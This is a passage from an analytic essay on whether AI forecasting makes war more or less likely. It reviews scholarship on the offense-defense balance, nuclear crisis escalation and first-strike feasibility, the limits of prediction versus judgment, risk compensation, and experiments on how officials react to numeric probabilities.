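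Their cyberattack model is closer to foresight because both sides are searching for the same kind of information. In a piece of software with *N* undiscovered flaws, the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) usable flaws. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker can use 1.6 if each side finds 2, 2.5 if each finds 5, 1.6 again if each finds 8, and none if each finds all 10. The defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

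The openings in a country's defences may not be like flaws in software, and even very good foresight may not close them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for the reversal, but not necessary. One is gap exploitation, in which an attacker with modest resources can find weak points that the defender has left uncovered. Foresight probably meets this condition, since an attacker with a planning system can test many routes and dates and choose one that the target has not considered.

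Another condition is local defence superiority, which means that a defender who fully covers a point can hold it. Defenders can do this for a software flaw by fixing it, but they can do it against an invasion only if they have the troops or allies to act on the warning.

Defensive saturation, in which the defender eventually covers every point, is the most doubtful condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails this test, because a ship can't surround itself with interceptors without them getting in each other's way. More missiles on both sides would then mean more hits. A defender might be able to watch every road an army's tanks could use, but war plans also include deception, sabotage and timing. An attacker who expects the target to predict its plan can invent another, so the number of possible plans isn't fixed, unlike the number of flaws in a finished program.

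The last condition, aggregative success, is that an attacker achieves something if it gets through at any single point, and nothing otherwise. This fits an invasion but not a nuclear first strike, in which the attacker has to find nearly all of the other side's weapons because a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities. Only very good foresight would make such a strike possible. The order could therefore be the opposite of the one in the models, with more investment favouring the attacker only at the end.

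Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) say in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that the effects of having more of an existing capability are easier to predict than the effects of a new one. Running thousands of simulations overnight instead of a few would expand an existing capability. Reliably inferring a rival's intentions would be a new one, and the scaling argument is much less informative about it. The argument is most convincing for warning of a conventional invasion by an opponent of similar strength, and much weaker for small states and nuclear forces.

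If foresight does help attackers first, states could be worse off during the transition. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with little military spending. They are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to deter attack and any war is also large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive. States whose foresight tools improved together might therefore pass through the worst range before reaching a safer one, or stay there if the tools stopped improving.

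Even if the balance eventually shifted to defence, the defender would not always have the better aims. A regime that seized a province before the shift could use the same warning systems to keep it.

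## The view that machine foresight makes crises more dangerous

AI forecasts could also make war more likely between governments that both want to avoid one. There are two separate arguments for this, both mainly about nuclear crises. The first is that vivid and confident forecasts may convince people that an attack is coming when it isn't. The second is that a first strike may start to look feasible if AI can predict where a rival's nuclear weapons are.

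### How generated scenarios could distort a crisis

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, makes the argument about perception in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026). He distinguishes forecasting from foresight in a narrower sense, which means exploring possible futures so that planners are less surprised by them. A war game about a nuclear attack on Guam can be useful even if such an attack is very unlikely, because nobody treats the game as a prediction. A generative model can write the same scenario, attach a probability and animate it on a map, and a commander may then mistake the scenario for a finding. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and thinks it could make a nuclear crisis worse through three mechanisms.

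One danger is that planners get used to catastrophe. Intelligence analysts have usually been reluctant to predict rare disasters, because such predictions mostly turn out wrong and can hurt their careers. A model will write as many nuclear scenarios as its users ask for. Johnson fears that if a system keeps producing scenarios in which China answers American naval patrols with nuclear weapons, staff will begin to plan around that response, however implausible it is. He also expects the scenarios to lean towards escalation, because language models learn from a literature that covers wars much more than crises that ended quietly.

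A system may also classify an ambiguous act as hostile with more certainty than the evidence justifies. After the United States bombed Iran in 2025, Iran struck back at an American base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised this as restraint. Johnson thinks a generative system might have classed it simply as aggression. He doesn't test this, and the forecasting results described earlier count against it, since a system that could not read political context would struggle to match the best human forecasters on political questions. He is more convincing about how systems present their conclusions. A screen that displays "escalatory (high confidence)" hides the other explanations a good analyst would mention.

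The remaining mechanism is a feedback loop in which simulated crises shape real behaviour. Johnson illustrates it with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% chance that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer objects that China may only be holding an exercise, but the admiral fears another Pearl Harbor and disperses aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. China's system classifies this as preparation for an American strike and estimates the chance of one at 91%, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95%.

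Raising the estimate from 82% to 95% in that last step means moving from odds of about 4.6 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1. To justify that change, China would have to be about four times as likely to mobilise if it were planning an attack as if it were not. That might be reasonable on an ordinary day. But once the American aircraft have dispersed, a frightened China would probably mobilise even if it were not planning an attack, so its mobilisation is weak evidence and the estimate should hardly move. Designers could reduce this error by making the system allow for its own side's actions, though the system would need information about those actions and how they looked from Beijing.

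Johnson bases his argument on theory, earlier research on intelligence failures and automation bias (people's tendency to defer to machines), other people's simulations with language models, and two fictional scenarios. He wrote the scenarios with help from language models, including ChatGPT, and does not present them as predictions. He has not measured how often any of the three mechanisms occurs.

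Some of the evidence Johnson cites counts against this view. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, making observers less likely to mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. Johnson accepts that AI could support restraint in the right institutions, as Holmes and Wheeler hope. He proposes war games with different combinations of people and machines, which could show whether AI-generated scenarios change what commanders do.

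### Could AI expose hidden nuclear forces?

The argument about capability applies even if everyone reads the forecasts correctly. A secure second strike depends largely on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Finding them partly means predicting their locations from incomplete data, and AI is getting better at that kind of prediction.

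In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast, and say that scientists disagree about how much AI will speed up research. They also warn that understanding a rival better can encourage "adventurism", because it may make leaders confident that they would win.

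*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case. It argues that a disarming first strike has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive, because an attacker would need to watch all of the rival's forces at once, destroy them almost simultaneously and intercept whatever survived. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a country with a large lead in AI could then afford these capabilities.

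His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state can always defeat missile defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, a rival could no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

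Pimpale's figures don't quite support his conclusion. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, while the tenfold reduction he predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious. In the accounts of two rocket companies that he cites, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of what they were. His forecast depends heavily on his expectation that production and components will also become cheaper. It also requires the rival to gain little from AI during the same years.

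### Fearon on countermeasures and testing

Fearon, who developed the bargaining model, doubts that AI could make a first strike reliable. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, he argues that a state under threat has many ways to respond, even if it has no advanced AI. It can build decoys, hide its forces better, add other means of delivery and isolate its command networks from outside connections. It can also act at random. If a commander privately tosses a coin to decide where to send his launchers, no system can predict the result before he gives the order.

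The attacker also needs almost everything to go right. Suppose it has to destroy 50 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all 50 is only about 60%. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one successful deception might protect many launchers at once.

Fearon's most important point for AI forecasting is that nobody can test a plan for a disarming strike. Forecasters become well calibrated by making many predictions and learning how they turned out, but nobody has ever carried out a disarming strike on a major nuclear power, and nobody can rehearse one against the real target. A general staff could run thousands of simulations, but they would all depend on assumptions about the rival's secrets. Fearon thinks that AI might improve these simulations, but that it would be very hard to tell whether the resulting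 forecasts were better or badly misleading. An aggressive actor that understood this would distrust a forecast that gave a high probability of success, but a reckless one might trust it.

He wrote before Pimpale and does not address the argument about costs directly. But many countermeasures are cheap. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, both of the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that a state can protect its mobile launchers by driving them faster or covering roads with netting, and that decoys often cost much less than interceptors. The cost-exchange ratio might therefore still favour the defender even if AI made the attacker's hardware much cheaper.

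Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less sure that states will adapt in time. If a government used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected, its rival might see nothing new and have no reason to respond. The rival could then be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. Something like this may have happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally realise, although it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

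### A 95% effective strike

Attackers may not need a perfect first strike, so the argument also depends on how much failure a leader would accept. According to Rodriguez's written summary of the interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that even a 95% effective first-strike capability would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. If the rival had 300 warheads, 15 would survive such a strike. Missile defences might stop a few, but the rest could destroy several of the attacker's largest cities.

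The outcome could also vary widely around that average. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine might face far more than 15. He calls a first strike "a huge gamble" even for a leader who believes it is certain to work, because it would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

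A serious opposing view, called damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. Its supporters accept that 15 nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe but insist that 300 would be far worse. Their reasoning is most dangerous when a leader thinks war may be coming anyway. Suppose he expects 15 warheads to hit his country if he strikes first, and 300 if the rival does. If he cares only about how many warheads hit it, he will prefer to strike first whenever he thinks the chance of a full attack is above 15/300, or 5%.

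If he thinks the first 15 explosions would do half as much harm as all 300, because they would destroy the capital and the biggest cities, the threshold rises to 50%. If he thinks the two outcomes are almost equally terrible, he will wait unless he is nearly certain of an attack. Much of the disagreement over whether a 95% effective strike matters is therefore about how much worse 300 explosions would be than 15, which no forecasting system can settle. The calculation also leaves out everyone the strike would kill in the other country, as an aggressive leader might.

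### Why a false belief could be enough

In the editors' introduction to Kreps and colleagues, contributors Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn that a state might attack because it believed a rival was close to being able to disarm it. This could happen even if no such first-strike capability existed, and a denial from the rival would carry little weight.

Suppose state B expects to lose 50 units of whatever it values if it strikes first, because A would retaliate. If A strikes first, B expects to lose 60, as long as enough of its forces survive to stop A from dictating terms. B will then strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack by A is above 50/60, or about 83%. Now suppose B comes to believe, wrongly, that A's AI has located its weapons. B now expects that an attack would leave it at A's mercy and that it would lose 100, so its threshold falls to 50%, even if A's plans haven't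 changed. If B's warning system also overstates the chance of an attack, as Johnson fears, B is even more likely to pass that lower threshold and strike.

Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack out of the blue is unlikely, even if a leader believed his chances had improved. He worries more about this kind of mutual fear in a severe crisis.

States might also respond in ways that stop short of an attack but make one more likely. Pimpale expects them to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy adds that a government might give junior commanders authority to launch in case an attack cut them off from the leadership. These measures make it harder to disarm a state but increase the risk of accidental nuclear war. The political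 scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) suggests that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Fear of AI could therefore lead governments to rely on it more in a crisis.

### Who decides, and who advises

Some critics think these worries are exaggerated because governments will not let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers (2026), makes this case. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a human to remain involved in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a launch. Political leaders are unlikely to give up a decision this important, and authoritarian leaders guard their power even more closely. A study of more than 9,000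 requests by China's armed forces for AI projects found none for AI to make nuclear decisions.

This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will start a nuclear war by itself, but Johnson's mechanisms do not require anyone to delegate a launch, and people give all the orders in his scenarios. AI Frontiers also maintains that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But a president usually has no independent knowledge of what a rival's missile brigades did in the past hour, and software may have chosen which reports he saw and in what order. If he is frightened and the system confirms his fears, he can follow its advice without going against his own judgement.

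The same article notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas anyone raises, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its early days, before there had been time to reject them. New missiles could reduce the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. With so little time, the first idea might well come from a machine, and a law that keeps the final decision in human hands would not prevent that.

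## The view that forecasts will rarely decide matters of war

The hopeful, neutral and alarmed views of AI foresight all assume that forecasts will be good enough, and leaders attentive enough, for AI to change decisions about war. Some scholars of military technology doubt this. They point out that AI predicts best when it has plenty of examples and a clear goal, and that decisions about war rarely come with either. If they are right, better forecasting will prevent or cause few wars.

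### Too few wars to learn from

Wars are rare and each differs from the last, whereas an online advertiser can test its predictions on millions of people a day. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from a list by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war complicates all of them. The conditions include large sets of past cases, clear feedback, and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay notes that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, whatever it has learned will go out of date sooner.

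Part of this argument is out of date. Another condition was that the task should not need long chains of reasoning or wide background knowledge. Language models now handle both well enough to rival the best human forecasters on short-range political questions, though they still have few wars to learn from.

Forecasters can partly make up for the shortage by choosing better comparisons. Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts* that how often any two countries fight in a given year is almost useless as a starting point, because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. Rao prefers the International Crisis Behavior project's records, which cover only crises in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have involved no violence, and 17% have become full-scale wars. Crises that began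 with a violent act led to serious clashes or war 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with a nonviolent military move such as a mobilisation.

Part of that gap exists because a crisis that starts with shooting is already close to a serious clash. The figures also cover only escalation, and predicting who will win is harder. Nobody has empirically proven any of the competing theories of military outcomes, in the view of the military scholar Stephen Biddle, as described in a blog post from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data. Even the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength lacks support.

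Some evidence counts against the sceptics. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard measure of relative military power predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and its improvement over guessing was about ten times as large. Political scientists had evidently been getting too little out of their data. But because the original improvement was tiny, the new measure may still leave most outcomes unexplained.

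### Rivals who change the problem

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect a clever opponent to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving. If AI makes an army's tanks easy to find, that army might turn to subversion, feed the system false data, or try to split the alliance it is fighting. Wars could then last longer and end less clearly.

In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke, who later worked on the satellite study, gave a more basic reason for doubt. In Fearon's model, the terms each government would accept already reflect anything both can observe, such as the size of each army. War therefore breaks out because of something at least one of them doesn't know, and an outside forecaster is unlikely to know it either. Gartzke expected researchers to become good at predicting crises, but little better than chance at predicting which crises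 would become wars.

Rao's figures suggest this view is somewhat too pessimistic, because the way a crisis begins gives a forecaster some information. Commitment problems can also cause wars between states that know the same facts. More importantly, Gartzke's argument applies to outside observers. A government planning an attack already knows whether it intends to start a war. It wants to know whether the attack will succeed, and it can give the forecasting system its own secrets.

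### Deciding what an outcome is worth

Someone with a perfect forecast still has to decide what to do. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) separates prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. A weather app can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Good data and clear judgment are both scarce in war, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think they become more valuable as prediction gets easier, because a decision requires all three.

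In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, judgment also takes effort, because someone has to think through the payoff in each possible situation. A war can produce a great many situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect machines to take over logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and people to keep strategy and command. Planning falls between the two because it has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments.

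A simple example shows how much this limits the influence of forecasts. Suppose an operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, success is worth 10 to a leader, and an AI system predicts the result correctly 80% of the time. If the leader counts failure as a loss of 20, he would not attack without the system, because he would lose 5 on average. When the system predicts success, attacking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so he attacks. If he counted failure as a loss of 50, attacking would be worth −2 even after a prediction of success, so he still would not attack.

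In this example, the system can change the decision of any leader who rates the harm of failure between 2.5 and 40. A leader who rates it below 2.5 attacks even when the system predicts failure, and one who rates it above 40 never attacks. Because this range is wide, the need for judgment does not by itself make forecasts unimportant. Goldfarb and Lindsay do not claim that it does, and in a passage reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop, they call the overall effect of cheaper prediction on decisions "indeterminate".

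Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction can also make results more variable by allowing people to take more risks. The leader who counts a failed attack as a loss of 20 never suffered one before he had the system. With it, he gains 2 per opportunity on average, but one opportunity in ten ends in a failed attack.

Software can also take over some of the judgment without anyone noticing. A program that ranks three plans needs a rule for weighing speed against casualties, and whoever wrote that rule has made a political choice.

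### Organisations that prefer not to know

Organisations can also disregard the forecasts they commission. Lindsay recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he thought nobody could write software that would work the first time, against unknown weapons and decoys, in a war nobody could rehearse. People told him they knew the software couldn't be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research. Parnas concluded that the organisation was too busy promoting the programme to judge the work.

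Military organisations often have vague and disputed goals, and Lindsay says they tend to fall back on measuring their own performance. In Vietnam, American officials relied heavily on counts of enemy dead. An AI system trained on those counts might have predicted the next month's figure very accurately without showing whether the United States was winning.

Leaders have also overruled analysts whose conclusions they disliked, and they could overrule a machine's forecasts too. But an organisation that ignores unwelcome forecasts may still use welcome ones. If a ministry runs a model ten times with different assumptions and passes on only the most encouraging result, that misleading forecast may well influence the decision.

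### The argument for a tragic sensibility

The military ethicist Neil Renic thinks AI could damage the way leaders reason about war even when its numbers are useful. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers two tests from just war theory, the tradition about when and how it is right to fight. The test of "reasonable prospect of success" rules out wars that a state is unlikely to win, because they would kill people for nothing. The newer test of "the probability of escalation" discourages limited force, such as a missile strike or a no-fly zone, when it is likely to grow into open war.

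Machines look better suited to these two tests than to the rest of the theory because both tests require something like a probability estimate. People have made these estimates badly, often because of fear, a desire for revenge or overconfidence. A machine has no grievances and can read far more than any human adviser.

Renic still considers the hope largely misplaced, partly because success in war has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale, will and luck are hard to measure, so a system built on counts of troops and equipment may lead its users to neglect them. He is more worried that leaders will treat war as an engineering problem and stop asking what kind of peace they want and how much they should sacrifice for it. He wants them to cultivate a "tragic sensibility", by which he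 means accepting that foresight has limits, uncertainty is permanent and unconstrained ambition is dangerous.

On escalation, he worries that working with such systems will encourage action for its own sake, as when a goalkeeper dives at a penalty instead of standing still. He cites a report that Israeli personnel normally spent only 20 seconds on each target chosen by the AI system Lavender before authorising a bombing, though he admits the parallel is imperfect. One of his remedies is to leave room for slow debate, even if that is less efficient.

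Many of these objections also apply to people. Renic calls the human record dismal and notes that experts in Russia and the West widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. He doesn't compare their forecasts with a machine's, so he has not shown that AI would do worse. Planners could also get around the vagueness of "success" by asking for a separate forecast of each possible result. Renic argues more persuasively that no forecast can establish which result would be worth a war. But a tragic sensibility restrains only leaders who have one, and an aggressive ruler has little reason to develop it.

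### How decision-support systems add complexity

*Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026), in the same journal issue, examines what could go wrong inside the software. It describes a hypothetical system that advises a government on whether to use force. One set of models monitors sensors for departures from peacetime conditions, such as missile launches, while another searches intelligence, news and transcripts for anything unusual. Both feed a threat analysis, which other models use to suggest strategies.

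Interactive complexity arises because these parts depend on one another. An error in one sensor can distort the threat analysis and then the suggested strategy, by which point its source is hard to trace. The models also learn an adversary's habits from peacetime data, so they may fail when the adversary prepares for war and changes its behavior, which is when they matter most.

Software complexity makes it hard to understand how a system reached its answer. Users may then trust it too much and miss its errors, or trust it too little and ignore it. Dynamic complexity comes from the speed and scale of AI. Reports reach the system with different delays, so its picture of the present might combine this morning's satellite image with last week's intercepted message. Assaad and Williams doubt that anyone could fully test such a system before a real crisis.

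They studied a hypothetical system and did not measure how often these failures occur. Their argument also only partly supports the sceptics, because a wrong forecast can still decide what happens if a leader trusts it and goes to war.

### Opening moves and aftermath

The sceptics are least convincing about questions that will soon have a clear answer. Planning a war involves many such questions, though some are still hard.

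| Question | Clear answer soon? | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| When will the target receive new air-defence missiles? | Yes | The target may hide or change the date |
| Will an ally's parliament vote for military aid this month? | Yes | Party bargaining |
| Will the rival strike within a week of a blockade? | Yes | The rival can conceal its plan or change it |
| Will the capital fall within two weeks? | Yes | Nobody knows how hard the defenders will fight |
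| Will the inhabitants accept an occupation? | No, it may take years | Few similar cases, and much depends on the occupier |
| Will the war have been worth fighting? | Perhaps never | People value the results differently |

An attacker may need answers only to questions like the first four to start a war, but to see that it should not start one, it may need to know how the inhabitants will behave and how the war will end. Researchers have much less evidence that anyone can predict these. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looked for topics on which long-range geopolitical forecasters had "a sporting chance", and chose whether national borders and countries' nuclear status would change. Those things usually change slowly and for fairly well known reasons, which makes them much easier to forecast than the behaviour of an occupied population.

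NATO won quickly when it intervened in Libya in 2011, and Renic thinks a sufficiently advanced AI system would surely have confirmed beforehand that it would. But Libya then collapsed politically, and slave markets eventually appeared there. A correct forecast of the military result would not have helped anyone foresee this.

An accurate forecast of whether an initial invasion will succeed can even make a bad war more likely. Suppose a ruler would gain 10 from a conquest that the inhabitants accept, lose 15 from one that they resist for years, and lose 5 from a failed invasion. He believes there is a 70% chance that they would accept his rule, so he values a successful invasion at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If he thinks the invasion has only a 50% chance of success, he values attacking at 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.25, so he stays at peace.

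An AI system then finds a route and a date that raise the chance of success to 90%. He now values an attack at 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.75, so he invades. But if the true chance that the inhabitants will accept his rule is only 40%, a successful invasion is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −5, the same as a failed one. The system's forecast was correct. He had held back only because he feared losing the opening battles, and the system removed that fear without correcting his mistake about the occupation.

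Short-range forecasts can also prevent a war, by showing an attacker that the opening would fail or by giving the target time to prepare. They are much less useful for discouraging a war that would begin well and end badly. This weakness could persist as the tools improve, because developers can score thousands of short-range forecasts in a few months but may wait ten years to learn how an occupation turned out. A staff could estimate the aftermath from past occupations, much as Rao does for crises, but the estimate would be rough, and a ruler who wanted the war might easily dismiss it.

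## Do leaders take bigger risks when forecasts look precise?

A leader might also stop fearing a risk simply because a forecast puts a number on it. Suppose an admiral tells a president that a naval raid carries "some danger of a wider war", and the president rejects it. An AI system then puts the danger at 4%, and the president approves the raid, although the raid itself has not changed.

Her decision may be reasonable. If the raid is worth 1 to her without a wider war and −20 with one, she should approve it if the chance of war is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Perhaps she took "some danger" to mean 10%, which would make the raid worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. At 4%, it is worth 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16. But if the true chance is 8%, it is worth 0.92 − 1.6 = −0.68, and she has accepted a bad gamble because the number looked exact.

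A leader may also prefer known odds to unknown ones for their own sake, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Decision theorists mostly consider it irrational. But *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) mentions an argument that it is useful in national security, where officials already tend to be overconfident. By that argument, precise numbers could remove a useful source of caution.

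### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected or better informed. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car-safety rules. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without devices such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, largely because drivers took more risks in response. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths.

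Later studies reached different conclusions. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated, and found no significant sign that it made people drive carelessly. Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

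A forecast shows where a disaster is likely but doesn't soften it, so it is more like better road lighting than a seat belt. In Finland, Veli-Pekka Kallberg (1993) studied reflector posts, which mark the edge of the road at night. On narrow, winding roads, drivers went faster after dark and had more accidents after the posts were installed.

A leader could similarly take on more risk overall, even if every forecast she received was correct. Suppose that without an AI system she approves two operations in a decade, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. With the system, she finds and approves eight operations, each with only a 4% chance of disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to 28%. People in other countries, like Peltzman's pedestrians, share the danger but not the gain. Critics have blamed precise risk models for similar behaviour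 in banks.

### A test with words and numbers

The most direct test of the hypothesis comes from Friedman and colleagues. In August 2015 they surveyed 407 national security officials, mostly American officers at about the rank of colonel, and more than 3,000 members of the public recruited online. In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and analysts think they are in a compound in Manbij, Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, that special forces would "very likely" get them out alive if so, that there was an "even chance" of American casualties, and that harm to civilians was "unlikely". Others read 65%, 80%, 50% and 35% instead. Participants then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

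Other scenarios described a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. The table shows how much support for action changed when participants read numbers instead of words.

| Participants | Number | Scenario | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| National War College officials | 208 | All | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| National War College officials | 208 | Neutral hostage version | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
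| Air University officials | 199 | Neutral hostage version | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Online respondents | 1,458 | All | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Numbers did not make officials significantly bolder in any version of any scenario. They made the War College officials significantly more cautious in only one version out of nine, which could happen by chance. But the Air University officials, who read only that version, reacted almost as strongly, and their support for waiting also rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Together, these results are fairly good evidence against the hypothesis, but weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious in general.

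The choice of numbers may explain some of the caution. Friedman and colleagues gave each word the middle value of an equal band on a scale, so "unlikely" became 35%. According to earlier research that they cite, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" about 69% and "very likely" about 85%. On those readings, the words implied a 59% chance that the raid would bring the hostages home, while the numbers implied a 52% chance and more than twice the danger to civilians. Participants could see the scale, so some may have read the words as the researchers intended, but others may have been more cautious with the numbers because they made the raid look riskier. A 4% forecast could have the opposite effect, because a president who would have read "unlikely" as 16% would find the number reassuring.

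### People who write the numbers

The War College officials and another group of online respondents also estimated probabilities themselves, by answering 35 questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because their estimates were more extreme, at an average of 26 percentage points away from 50% compared with 19. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference in scores, which was not statistically significant among those who scored better than the median.

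Staff overconfidence may matter less if an AI system produces the forecast. But staff who supply the system's assumptions as percentages, such as the chance that an ally will open its airfields, could still carry their overconfidence into the result.

### Very small risks and trusted machines

The scenarios differed from the president's situation in two important ways. First, the forecasts came from human analysts, who stressed that their judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Forecasts from an AI system that had beaten the best human forecasters would probably be presented much more confidently. Second, the probabilities in the neutral hostage version ranged from 35% to 95%, so the reactions to it are weak evidence of how an official would treat a 4% chance of disaster.

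Psychologists have found that people often give a small probability too much weight when they read it in a description, and too little when they learn about it from experience. A president might therefore take the first forecast of a 4% chance that a raid will go badly very seriously, and the tenth rather lightly, because nine raids have gone well. But nine raids in a row would go well 69% of the time if the risk of each was 4%, and 47% of the time if it was 8%, so her run of successes would be weak evidence about whether the system was underestimating the danger by half. A good record on ordinary political questions wouldn't settle the matter either, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on events with a 50% chance and still underestimate rare disasters.

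### Signs that a forecast is reliable

Leaders consider how confident analysts are in a probability as well as the probability itself. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the National War College scenarios in which analysts estimated a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that hostages were in a compound. The analysts also said how much reliable evidence they had, how far they disagreed, and whether further study might change their view. Officials were more willing to act when the analysts agreed and when further study was unlikely to change the analysts' view. Reliable evidence had a similar effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

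When analysts expected their view to stay the same, officials rated waiting at 4.31 out of 7 if the analysts mostly agreed and 5.01 if they disagreed. When analysts thought further study might change their view, officials preferred to wait whether or not the analysts agreed.

In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme, but had no direct evidence of the rest of the programme. The CIA's director told George W. Bush that he had only low confidence in the judgement, and Bush declined to strike. In 2011, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director told Barack Obama that he put it at 60%. Obama approved a raid, partly because further study was unlikely to settle the question and bin Laden might leave.

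An AI system that combines several models' estimates into one figure can easily hide how much they differ. If three models estimate the risk of war at 1%, 3% and 8%, the average is 4%. A president who sees only the average doesn't see the disagreement, which was one of the signs that led officials to wait.

### How overconfident officials already are

The effect of a machine's forecast also depends on the human judgement it replaces. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners, who made 63,130 judgements between 2015 and 2023. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined". Friedman measured overconfidence by comparing these estimates with how often the statements were true.

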